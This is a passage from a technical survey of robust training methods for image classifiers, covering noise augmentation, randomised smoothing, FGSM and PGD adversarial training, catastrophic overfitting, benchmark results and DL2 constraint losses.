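Noise from a cube is a poor choice here, although robustness experiments usually use it. Doubling the cube's size lowered accuracy on clean images by nearly four more points and left the network less accurate than an ordinary one on corruptions other than noise. The mixture did far better. Training on noise from balls with a low but positive p, such as 0.5 or 1, even protected networks against cube noise better than training on cube noise did.

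On Tiny ImageNet, a larger and harder dataset, no single kind of noise significantly reduced the average corruption error, but mixtures reduced it by about 3 points. Ordinary image editing can reduce corruption error more than noise does. On CIFAR-10, AugMix, which blends several randomly edited copies of an image, cut the DenseNet's corruption error from 25.38% to 13.14%, and adding the noise mixture lowered it to 10.58%.

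Siedel and colleagues also tested noise too faint for people to notice easily, which seems the minimum a classifier should handle. On CIFAR-10, this noise raised the DenseNet's error rate from 5.37% to about 6.3%. Training on almost any noise except p = 0 noise removed most of the increase.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise training can also support a guarantee against attacks, provided that the system changes how it makes predictions. The best-known version of this method, randomised smoothing, comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). It works as follows:

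1. Train a network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel.
2. To classify a new image, run the network on many noisy copies of it and predict the class that wins the most votes.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower confidence limit p on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class.
4. If p is above one half, certify the prediction for every perturbation of Euclidean length less than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

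Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The proof bounds how quickly an attacker could shift the vote. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. In the worst case, all the network's errors lie on the far side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Even then, the winning class's probability only falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = R.

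This is consistent with the earlier finding that random sampling rarely locates adversarial examples, because the vote only has to estimate how often a noisy copy gets the winning class. That is a common event, so a few thousand draws estimate its probability well. The theorem then covers every direction of attack without testing any of them. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network underneath, which may have adversarial examples very close to the image. Those examples fill too little of the cloud of noisy copies to change the vote.

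Step 1 is necessary because an ordinary network would classify the noisy copies poorly. The ordinary ResNet-18 classified only 47% of draws correctly under uniform noise with ε = 0.12, and the noise here, with a standard deviation of 0.25, is more than three times as large by that measure. A larger σ extends the certificate to larger perturbations but makes the copies harder to classify.

The certificates take a lot of computation and are fairly small. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the program can certify a radius of about 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence. Using ten times as many copies increases that only to about 4.4σ. The radius is also Euclidean, so to cover a cube of half-width epsilon it must reach the corners, which are √d times epsilon from the centre. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.58 covers a cube with epsilon of only about 2.7/255, a third of the usual 8/255.

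### Training on the worst of several draws

Worst-of-k training is a compromise between training for the average case and training for the worst case. The program draws k random perturbations of an image, evaluates the network on each, and trains only on the one with the highest loss. With k = 1, this is ordinary noise training.

Training on randomly sampled perturbations barely helps against pixel noise, because even the worst of a million random draws is far less harmful than the true worst case. It works much better for rotations and shifts, because three numbers describe the whole perturbation: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift.

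*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image size. A grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift covers this range well enough to serve as a near-exhaustive attack. Nobody could build such a grid for changes to 3,072 separate pixel values. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under the grid attack, which counts an image as a failure if the network misclassifies any of its 775 versions.

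| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid attack | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| One random transformation | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |

Training with even a single random transformation per step greatly improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it hardly helped and lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points, while worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under attack by 21 points without that loss. Worst-of-10 training took about six times as long, since each step needs ten forward passes through the network but only one backward pass.

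Random search was also a stronger attack than gradient search in this setting. Ten random tries cut the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.13%, whereas 200 gradient steps cut it only to 62.69%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck.

They also tried a vote over randomly rotated and shifted copies of each input, which resembles randomised smoothing but provides no certificate. Combined with worst-of-10 training, voting raised accuracy under the grid attack to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. On MNIST, however, it lowered the standard network's accuracy under attack from 26.02% to 18.80%.

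A better loss can be worth more than a longer search. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original image and on the transformed one. On CIFAR-10, under the same kind of grid attack, they found:

- 58.29% accuracy with one random transformation and no penalty
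- 70.97% with the worst of 10 and no penalty
- 73.32% with one random transformation and the penalty
- 76.61% with the worst of 10 and the penalty.

Adding the penalty to a single random draw did slightly better than searching ten draws without it. Raising k from 10 to 20 improved the result little and took about three times as long. The best result, 78.79%, came from combining a penalty with a short gradient search over the three parameters. Gradient search can evidently produce useful training examples here even though it is a weak attack.

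Yang and colleagues also proved that robustness to such transformations needn't reduce ordinary accuracy if data is unlimited and the transformations don't change the labels. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that already appear at varying angles, ordinary accuracy rose from 95.48% with standard training to 96.13% with worst-of-10 training and the penalty.

In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang are more optimistic about single random draws. They studied 24 transformations, including blur, snow, fog and contrast changes. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on one random draw per step matched worst-of-10 training with a sixth of the computation. Their findings may differ from those of Engstrom and colleagues because their test was easier. It had fewer classes, and its attack tried 50 random versions of each image instead of a full grid.

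Sehwag and colleagues then trained one network on the full ImageNet with all 24 transformations, choosing one at random for each image. Its average accuracy under attack rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and its ordinary accuracy from 68.4% to 71.8%.

This training doesn't protect against pixel perturbations. On the ten-class subset, a network trained on all 24 transformations had 0% accuracy against an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2/255. Training on pixel perturbations doesn't protect against rotations and shifts either. Engstrom and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD pixel perturbations had only 6.02% accuracy under the rotation and shift grid. On MNIST, a network trained this way had 1.20% accuracy, compared with 26.02% for a standard network.

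### Tolerating a small failure rate

Another compromise, proposed in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), ignores a small fraction ρ of the ball, which the engineer chooses. For each image, the objective excludes the fraction ρ of perturbations with the highest losses and minimises the largest loss among the rest. With ρ = 0.01, the network has to do well on 99% of the ball. Setting ρ to zero gives the worst-case loss, except that it ignores sets of points with no volume, and setting it to one half gives the median loss.

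Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training overcompensates for rare events. They prove that, in the high-dimensional settings they study, tolerating a small share of failures removes the loss of ordinary accuracy that full robustness causes. It also removes the need for extra training data, whereas adversarial robustness can require an arbitrarily large amount.

Their algorithm draws several perturbations per image and concentrates on those with the highest losses. It does this using conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages over the worst share of outcomes. On CIFAR-10, they report beating every baseline by six percentage points on robustness to 99% of the perturbations in the cube.

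Zhang and colleagues could not confirm that advantage in their 2025 benchmark. With epsilon at 0.03, a ResNet-18 withstood at least 99% of random perturbations on 92.56% of correctly classified images after CVaR training, 94.90% after training with plain uniform noise and 98.01% after PGD training. CVaR training also took 20 times as long as training with plain noise.

Part of the disagreement may come from which images each group counts. Zhang and colleagues report that the original CVaR code included images the network had misclassified before any perturbation, which they excluded. Multiplying their results by clean accuracy to include those images again changes the ranking to about 89% for noise, 85% for ordinary training, 83% for CVaR and 82% for PGD. CVaR scores below plain noise with either method of counting.

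It also kept 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but its accuracy fell to zero under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. It probably seemed partly robust only because the PGD test was too weak.

The newest method in this group, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026), reintroduces gradients. It generates each training example by alternating between adding Gaussian noise and taking a gradient step that raises the loss while pulling the image back towards the original. Training then gives slightly less weight to the examples with the highest losses.

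A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 withstood 80.62% of random perturbations of size 0.2, compared with 77.03% after PGD training and 16.36% after ordinary training. Its accuracy under a PGD attack was 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for the PGD-trained network. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* describes this drop as nominal, but 13 percentage points seems more than nominal. The experiments also didn't test a network trained on plain noise, so they don't show how much of the gain requires gradients.

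### Mixing, cropping and generated images

In everyday use, data augmentation usually means edits far larger than an epsilon-ball allows. Flips, rotations and colour changes are the classical ones. Newer methods include:

- MixUp, which blends two images and their labels
- Manifold MixUp, which blends the network's internal representations of two images
- CutOut, which blanks out a patch
- CutMix, which pastes in a patch from another image
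- adding images from a generative model.

Researchers disagree about whether newer edits such as MixUp and CutMix help against attacks. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) surveys earlier results and lists three papers that found MixUp or Manifold MixUp beneficial and one, by Rebuffi and colleagues, that found MixUp harmful. For CutMix, one paper found a benefit and Rebuffi and colleagues found no effect. All these experiments also used classical edits, and nearly all fixed in advance the share of images to edit, so they could not isolate the effect of the newer edits.

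Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues therefore tested each method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both alone and with classical edits. They varied the share of edited images from 10% to 100%. Used alone, MixUp, Manifold MixUp and CutMix made a ResNet-18 considerably more vulnerable to PGD than no augmentation did. CutOut made it slightly more vulnerable, and generated images helped slightly at best. Classical edits alone clearly improved robustness, and combining them with a newer method generally did no better. The share of edited images also affected robustness, especially for MixUp and CutMix used alone.

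In the same experiments, Manifold MixUp and CutMix improved ordinary accuracy but made the network more vulnerable to attack. An engineer who measured only test accuracy would have missed the increased vulnerability.

The attacks in these tests changed each pixel by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10. Edits that improve robustness to such small perturbations may not help at 8/255. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutOut and generated images did improve robustness, but they also trained their networks on adversarial examples.

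## Training on perturbations found with gradients

Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a search for the perturbation that raises the current network's loss the most. If θ stands for the network's weights, L for the prediction loss and δ for the perturbation, the objective is

minimise over θ: the average over the training images of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in the epsilon-ball ].

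Training on random noise has the same objective, except that it averages the loss over the ball instead of taking the maximum. Flinkow and colleagues describe the min-max objective as two steps repeated for every batch. The training program first looks for the worst perturbation of each image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. During the second step, it treats the perturbations as fixed, although new weights would change which perturbation is worst.

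No practical method solves the inner problem exactly for a large network. Every search returns a point in the ball where the loss is at most the true maximum. A low training loss can therefore mean either that the network is robust or that the search has stopped working, and an engineer can't tell which from the loss alone.

### One gradient step: FGSM

Suppose the loss is close to linear inside the ball. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then

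L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.

As with a linear score, the worst case moves every pixel by ε, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε × sign(g).

As far as the linear approximation holds, the loss at x′ is then L(x) + ε × (|g₁| + … + |g_d|), so training on FGSM images adds the second term to the ordinary loss as a penalty on large gradient entries. With random noise, the first-order change in the loss averages to zero.

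For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst case at any epsilon. Cross-entropy is curved even then, but it depends only on the correct class's lead and always rises as the lead shrinks. If the lead is m and S is the sum of the absolute weights, the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the worst loss in the ball is

ln(1 + e^(−(m − εS))).

Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

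The formula resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of S to the loss. Here, however, S reduces the lead, so the penalty can fade once the classifier is confident enough, whereas an L1 penalty remains however large the lead is. If εS is 7.84, a lead of 4.6 gives a worst-case loss of about 3.3, but a lead of 12 gives only 0.016, and shrinking the weights further barely lowers the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer of an MNIST network kept its training error above 5%, whereas adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

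They then compared FGSM training with noise training on a maxout network, an early type of deep network. FGSM training gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its FGSM copy. The table shows how often each network misclassified FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

| Training | Error on FGSM images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% |
| Noise of exactly plus or minus ε per pixel | 86.2% |
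| FGSM | 17.9% |

FGSM training also reduced the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to 0.78% with a larger network and a different rule for when to stop training. On harder datasets, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Stored and recomputed attacks

An engineer could run FGSM once on a finished network, add the resulting images to the dataset, and continue training. This takes little compute, but it amounts to data augmentation with a fixed set of images. It doesn't solve the min-max problem, because the stored perturbations were the worst ones only for the old weights.

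The linear classifier shows what can go wrong. A fresh attack on the current weights w reduces the lead by ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|). A stored attack, computed from the old weights v, reduces it by

ε × (s₁w₁ + … + s_dw_d), where sᵢ is the sign of vᵢ.

If perturbations are recomputed as the weights change, the penalty they put on a weight is smallest when that weight is zero. With stored perturbations, the penalty keeps falling as the weight passes through zero and changes sign, after which the perturbation makes the image easier to classify. Training on stored images can therefore favour weights that a new attack would exploit. Including the original images in the dataset limits this effect, since the network is also trained to classify them correctly.

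Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed the attack against the current weights throughout training. Their results also show that a perturbation can be much less effective against a network with different weights. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of its own FGSM images, but only 40.9% of those computed on the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network, however, misclassified 17.9% of its own FGSM images and slightly more, 19.6%, of those computed on the ordinary network. This is a small warning sign, because perturbations computed from a network's own gradients should normally cause it to make the most errors.

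### Many gradient steps: PGD

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start at a random point x₀ in the epsilon-ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss: x_t + α × sign(gradient at x_t).
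4. Project the result back into the ball, by resetting any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. Do the same for pixels below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Flinkow and colleagues credit Madry and colleagues (2017) with proposing PGD for the inner problem. The number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten. A typical test setting, from the robustness-testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026), is 100 steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Training uses far fewer steps because it repeats the attack on every batch.

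An image with two pixels shows the difference between the methods. Let the pixels be (0.50, 0.20), with ε = 0.10, and suppose that changing them by u and v raises the loss by

2u − 0.5v + 20uv.

At the original image the gradient is (2, −0.5), so FGSM raises the first pixel by 0.10 and lowers the second by 0.10, which gives (0.60, 0.10). The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25, but it rises by only 0.05 because the product term reduces the increase when the pixels move in opposite directions.

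Suppose PGD uses a step size of 0.04 and starts at the random point (0.58, 0.17). The gradient there is (1.4, 1.1), and its second entry is now positive. A step of 0.04 in each pixel leads to (0.62, 0.21). The first pixel may not exceed 0.60, so projection gives (0.60, 0.21). Three more steps reach the corner with the highest loss in the square.

| Point | Pixels | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.60, 0.10) | 0.05 |
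| PGD, random start | (0.58, 0.17) | 0.13 |
| PGD, after one step | (0.60, 0.21) | 0.22 |
| PGD, after four steps | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.35 |

In a real network PGD has no guarantee of reaching the maximum, but it can follow a curved loss where FGSM cannot.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training lowers the loss at one corner of each cube, and a network can learn to have a low loss there without being robust elsewhere. Sometimes the network suddenly fails on nearly all PGD images while still classifying FGSM images correctly. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this problem, called catastrophic overfitting, in 2020.

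In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) reports that the accuracy under PGD-10 of a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, fell from 45% to 0.5% after one more pass through the data. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse came between the 19th and 21st passes.

Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches. In the interval that contained the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The FGSM step no longer worked as an attack, so the network was in effect training on harmless perturbations.

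A weak test would not reveal the problem. When Pan attacked the collapsing network with only three PGD steps of 2/255, its accuracy rose to 86%. Three such steps change a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting value, and the gradients they followed were misleading.

Further training doesn't undo the damage because the training loss changes little between the robust weights and the collapsed ones, so its slope does little to move the weights back. Pan measured the loss along a straight line from the robust weights to the collapsed ones. It varied by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value.

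*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) suggests instead that the network learns the perturbation as a backdoor trigger. In a backdoor attack, someone trains a network to give a particular answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. FGSM perturbations could act as triggers because they depend on the correct label, so a network could partly infer the label from the perturbation. This explanation seems compatible with Pan's, since it concerns what the network learns and Pan's concerns why training doesn't correct it.

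### Adding noise before the FGSM step

The simplest remedy moves the image to a random point before taking the gradient step. Wong and colleagues drew this point from the ball, took one FGSM-like step from it and clipped the result back into the ball. N-FGSM, a 2022 method by de Jorge and colleagues, used larger random noise and removed the clipping, according to *SORA* (2026), which reviews the remedies.

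*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same architecture and training schedule, without extra data. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Each accuracy is the average of three runs.

| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 min |
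| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 min |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 min |

The plain FGSM network scores 37%, even though it tends to collapse, because Pan and Yao tested the weights with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on a held-out set of images. They did this for every method, which let them discard everything after a collapse. An engineer who kept the final weights instead could end up with a network that has almost no robustness.

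A random start helped on average but was unreliable. Its standard deviation across the three runs was 5.33 points, compared with 0.41 for N-FGSM. Its average agrees with the 43.21% that *Auto-ART* gives for Wong and colleagues' original network.

Random and gradient perturbations work much better together than separately. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, networks trained only on noise had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack. Training with FGSM alone is prone to collapse, but N-FGSM, which combines the two, reaches 47.77% accuracy in the same time as plain FGSM. A plausible reason is that the noise causes training to compute gradients at different points in and around the ball, so distorting the loss near the original image isn't enough to defeat the training attack.

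Other remedies change the loss. GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at neighbouring points, which keeps the loss closer to linear and so brings FGSM's perturbations closer to the true worst case. Training with GradAlign takes nearly three times as long as with N-FGSM and gives almost the same robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, it took about 10 hours, compared with 8 for PGD training with weight averaging, and produced a less robust network. LIET removes information about the label during training, which fits the trigger explanation.

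Pan's remedy is to keep a running average of the weights and replace the current weights with it if accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. This doesn't fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually deteriorates too. Pan therefore combined the reset with a loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs with this loss collapsed without the reset, but none of the four did with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and took about half the training time of PGD.

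Four successful runs are weak evidence of reliability because, by Pan's calculation, they are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. Monitoring PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images can also miss a collapse. In one run without the reset, that accuracy stayed high while the model collapsed on the test images.

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This is clearly true against PGD without weight averaging, but that comparison is uneven because the fast methods all used averaging. Compared with PGD with averaging, N-FGSM is 2.7 points behind on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny ImageNet, but takes less than a third of the training time. LIET is within half a point of PGD with averaging on all three datasets, and slightly ahead on Tiny ImageNet.

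### The cost in computation

An ordinary weight update needs one forward and one backward pass. FGSM training needs a second pair of passes to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. PGD with K steps needs K + 1 pairs, so PGD-10 takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times.

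They reduced this computation by using a strong attack only at the end of training. They first trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with a one-step gradient attack. A much shorter second stage used 224-by-224-pixel images and a three-step attack. For a medium-sized vision transformer, shrinking the images cut the computation by three quarters. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 73.0% on unaltered images, and from 54.5% to 52.5% under PGD-20.

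Using three gradient steps instead of one in the first stage doubled that stage's computation but left accuracy under PGD-20 at 52.5%. In the second stage, a stronger attack of three steps instead of one raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 73.0%.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust training usually report a network's accuracy on unaltered images without saying what an ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, filled in the missing comparison for all 186 networks on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. Where a published figure existed for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, the robust networks were behind by these averages:

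- 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255
- 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255
- 8.5 points on ImageNet at ε = 4/255.

These figures are only rough estimates of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the ordinary networks came from different papers with different training recipes. The gaps to the best ordinary networks of any kind are larger, at 12, 29 and 18 points.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images may shrink with more training data. Casadio and colleagues mention work in which it disappeared as the training set grew. The RobustBench networks still lose some accuracy, but the most robust ones lose much less than the average. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust average 93.65% on unaltered images, compared with 87.49% for all 98 networks.

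### Overfitting to the training attack

A network can become good at withstanding the attack it trained on without becoming equally robust to others, and catastrophic overfitting is an extreme case of this. *Adversarial Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Termini, 2023) describes networks that mainly learn to recognise one type of attack, and studies whether mixing images and averaging weights can help.

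In Pan and Yao's comparison, averaging the weights raised the PGD-trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 3 points. Averaging adds almost no training time.

The choice of test can also change which method looks best. Under PGD-50, LIET scored 55.97% and PGD training with weight averaging scored 54.17%, but under AutoAttack the order was reversed. Another fast method, SSAT, kept 51.46% accuracy under PGD-50 but only 38.33% under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have overestimated its robustness by about 13 points.

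Part of the explanation is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer point towards its adversarial examples. Adversarial training can accidentally cause this, because a network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by making its gradients less useful to the attack. Adding PGD steps may not help, because every step relies on those gradients.

AutoAttack is less likely to overestimate robustness because it combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and adjust their step sizes automatically. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and the fourth is Square Attack, the guided random search. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that Square Attack needs no gradients, so masked gradients are unlikely to inflate the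 result. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

### Augmentation and generated images

Data augmentation does little against strong attacks on its own, but it can greatly improve adversarial training. Training on attacked images makes a network robust around each training image, and additional images help that robustness carry over to images the network has never seen. Most adversarial training already includes ordinary data augmentation. Pan and Yao shift and flip the images for every method they test, and Wang and colleagues use MixUp, CutMix and other random edits on ImageNet.

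Images from generative models have produced the largest measured gains. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and a pool of 50 million images from a diffusion model. They varied the share of generated images and tested with PGD-40 at ε = 8/255.

| Share of generated images | Unaltered images | PGD-40 |
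|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| All | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Adding generated images raised both accuracy under attack and ordinary accuracy by 17 points, so this experiment showed no trade-off between them. A network trained only on generated images did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of real and generated images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, which a large transformer easily overfits, so the gain could well be smaller for other architectures.

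The generated images went into a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the original image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images. The perturbation comes from ten gradient steps meant to maximize this difference. This is a PGD-style search, but it uses the change in the network's output instead of the error against the correct label.

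Pan and Yao argue that training on hundreds of millions of generated images can blur the line between training and test data, which may make a network look more robust than it is. They therefore banned extra data from their benchmark. Some caution seems justified, but the size of any such bias is unclear, and a gain of 17 points would be hard to explain by bias alone.

### The best current results

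The table shows the leading RobustBench networks according to Bunzel's July 2026 survey, and the best results from Wu and colleagues. All robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, with distance measured by the largest change to any pixel value.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
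| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | RobustBench leader | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The top three entries on the leaderboard all use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network's internal features after training. These entries date from 2024, and Bunzel found no newer ones. The networks from Wu and colleagues are slightly less robust but noticeably more accurate on unaltered images, and many engineers would prefer them for that reason.

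RobustBench's ImageNet list also leaves out a stronger result. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same epsilon. They trained it only on perturbations from a cube, but it also beat earlier networks trained this way by about 14 points against attacks limited by Euclidean distance.

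Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably since 2020, when random-start FGSM training reached 43%, but recent gains have required much more computation. Wu and colleagues raised their AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97% by using a larger transformer and training it for 10,000 passes through the data instead of 2,000. At the training speeds they report, this took about 16 times as long on the same hardware. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) calls robustness unsolved even on CIFAR-10 and cites work by Bartoldson and colleagues suggesting that scaling up existing adversarial training is highly inefficient.

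## Training with a constraint loss

Adversarial training always penalises a low probability for the correct label. An engineer may want the network to meet a different condition, such as "the output moves by at most 10" or "an image of a car scores higher for truck than for dog". A constraint loss turns such a condition into a number that training can reduce.

### From a condition to a loss

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known rules for this translation. A DL2 condition consists of comparisons between numbers, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The numbers can be pixel values, class probabilities, distances between two outputs, or anything else that has a gradient almost everywhere.

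| Condition | Loss |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | max(a − b, 0) |
| a differs from b | a positive constant if a equals b, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

The remaining cases follow from these four. "a equals b" means a is at most b and b is at most a, so its loss is the distance between them. "a is below b" means a is at most b and the two differ. The program handles "not" by rewriting the formula until only plain comparisons remain. For example, "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)". "If A then B" is rewritten as "(not A) or B".

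The loss is zero exactly when the condition holds. Losses are never negative, so the sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero. Their product is zero if at least one of them is zero.

For standard robustness, Casadio and colleagues set the limit on output movement at 10 and give the constraint loss a weight of 0.2. If a perturbation moves the output by 14, the constraint loss is 14 − 10 = 4, which adds 0.8 to the total loss. A movement of 12 adds 0.4, and a movement of 10 or less adds nothing.

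The loss for a condition with "or" is the product of the losses for its parts. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to put either almost all or almost none of its probability on the classes that show people. If the total probability of these classes must be at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, a network that gives them 0.4 has a loss of (0.4 − 0.1) × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.15.

The size of the loss depends on the units and on how the engineer writes the condition. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) point out that DL2 assigns a loss of 1 for violating "21 is at most 20" and 1,000 for violating "21,000 is at most 20,000", although both values are 5% over their limits. Writing a condition twice, joined by "and", doubles its loss without changing its meaning.

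Applied to the four robustness conditions, the rules give these losses at a point x in the ball around an image x₀, ignoring ties:

| Condition | Constraint loss at x | Uses the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | Sum over the other classes of max(their score − correct class's score, 0) | Yes |
| Strong classification robustness | max(threshold − correct class's score, 0) | Yes |
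| Standard robustness | max(distance the output moved − δ, 0) | No |
| Lipschitz robustness | max(distance the output moved − L × distance the input moved, 0) | No |

DL2 can express classification robustness by writing "the correct class scores highest" as a list of comparisons joined by "and". Casadio and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the operation that picks the class with the highest score has no useful gradient, but the comparisons don't use that operation. If the correct class scores 3 and two others score 5 and 4, the loss is (5 − 3) + (4 − 3) = 3. Fischer and colleagues use this translation when they search for inputs of a given class, and Flinkow and colleagues trained networks with it in 2026.

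### The search behind "for every point"

These losses apply to a single point, while a robustness condition covers the whole ball. Fischer and colleagues bridge the gap by looking for a counterexample. For each batch, their program does the following:

1. It takes a batch of training images.
2. For each image, it uses PGD to look for a point in the ball that minimises the loss of the negated condition.
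3. It computes the loss of the original condition at that point, multiplies it by a weight and adds the cross-entropy.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to lower the total.

Step 2 uses the negation because a violation of "the output moves by at most 10" is a point where "the output moves by more than 10" holds. The loss of the negated condition measures how far the current point is from violating the original condition.

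An engineer could also put the ball into the formula, as "if x is within epsilon of the image, then P holds at x". The search would then have to reduce the sum of a distance in pixels and a distance in scores. These have different scales, so gradient steps tend to reduce mostly one of them. Fischer and colleagues therefore remove the ball from the formula and enforce it by projection, as PGD normally does. This also works for line segments, boxes and other convex regions that have a fast projection.

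Zero loss guarantees the condition only at the point that the search returns. As in adversarial training, other points in the ball may still violate the condition, and expressing it in logic doesn't make the search more thorough.

### How the four conditions relate

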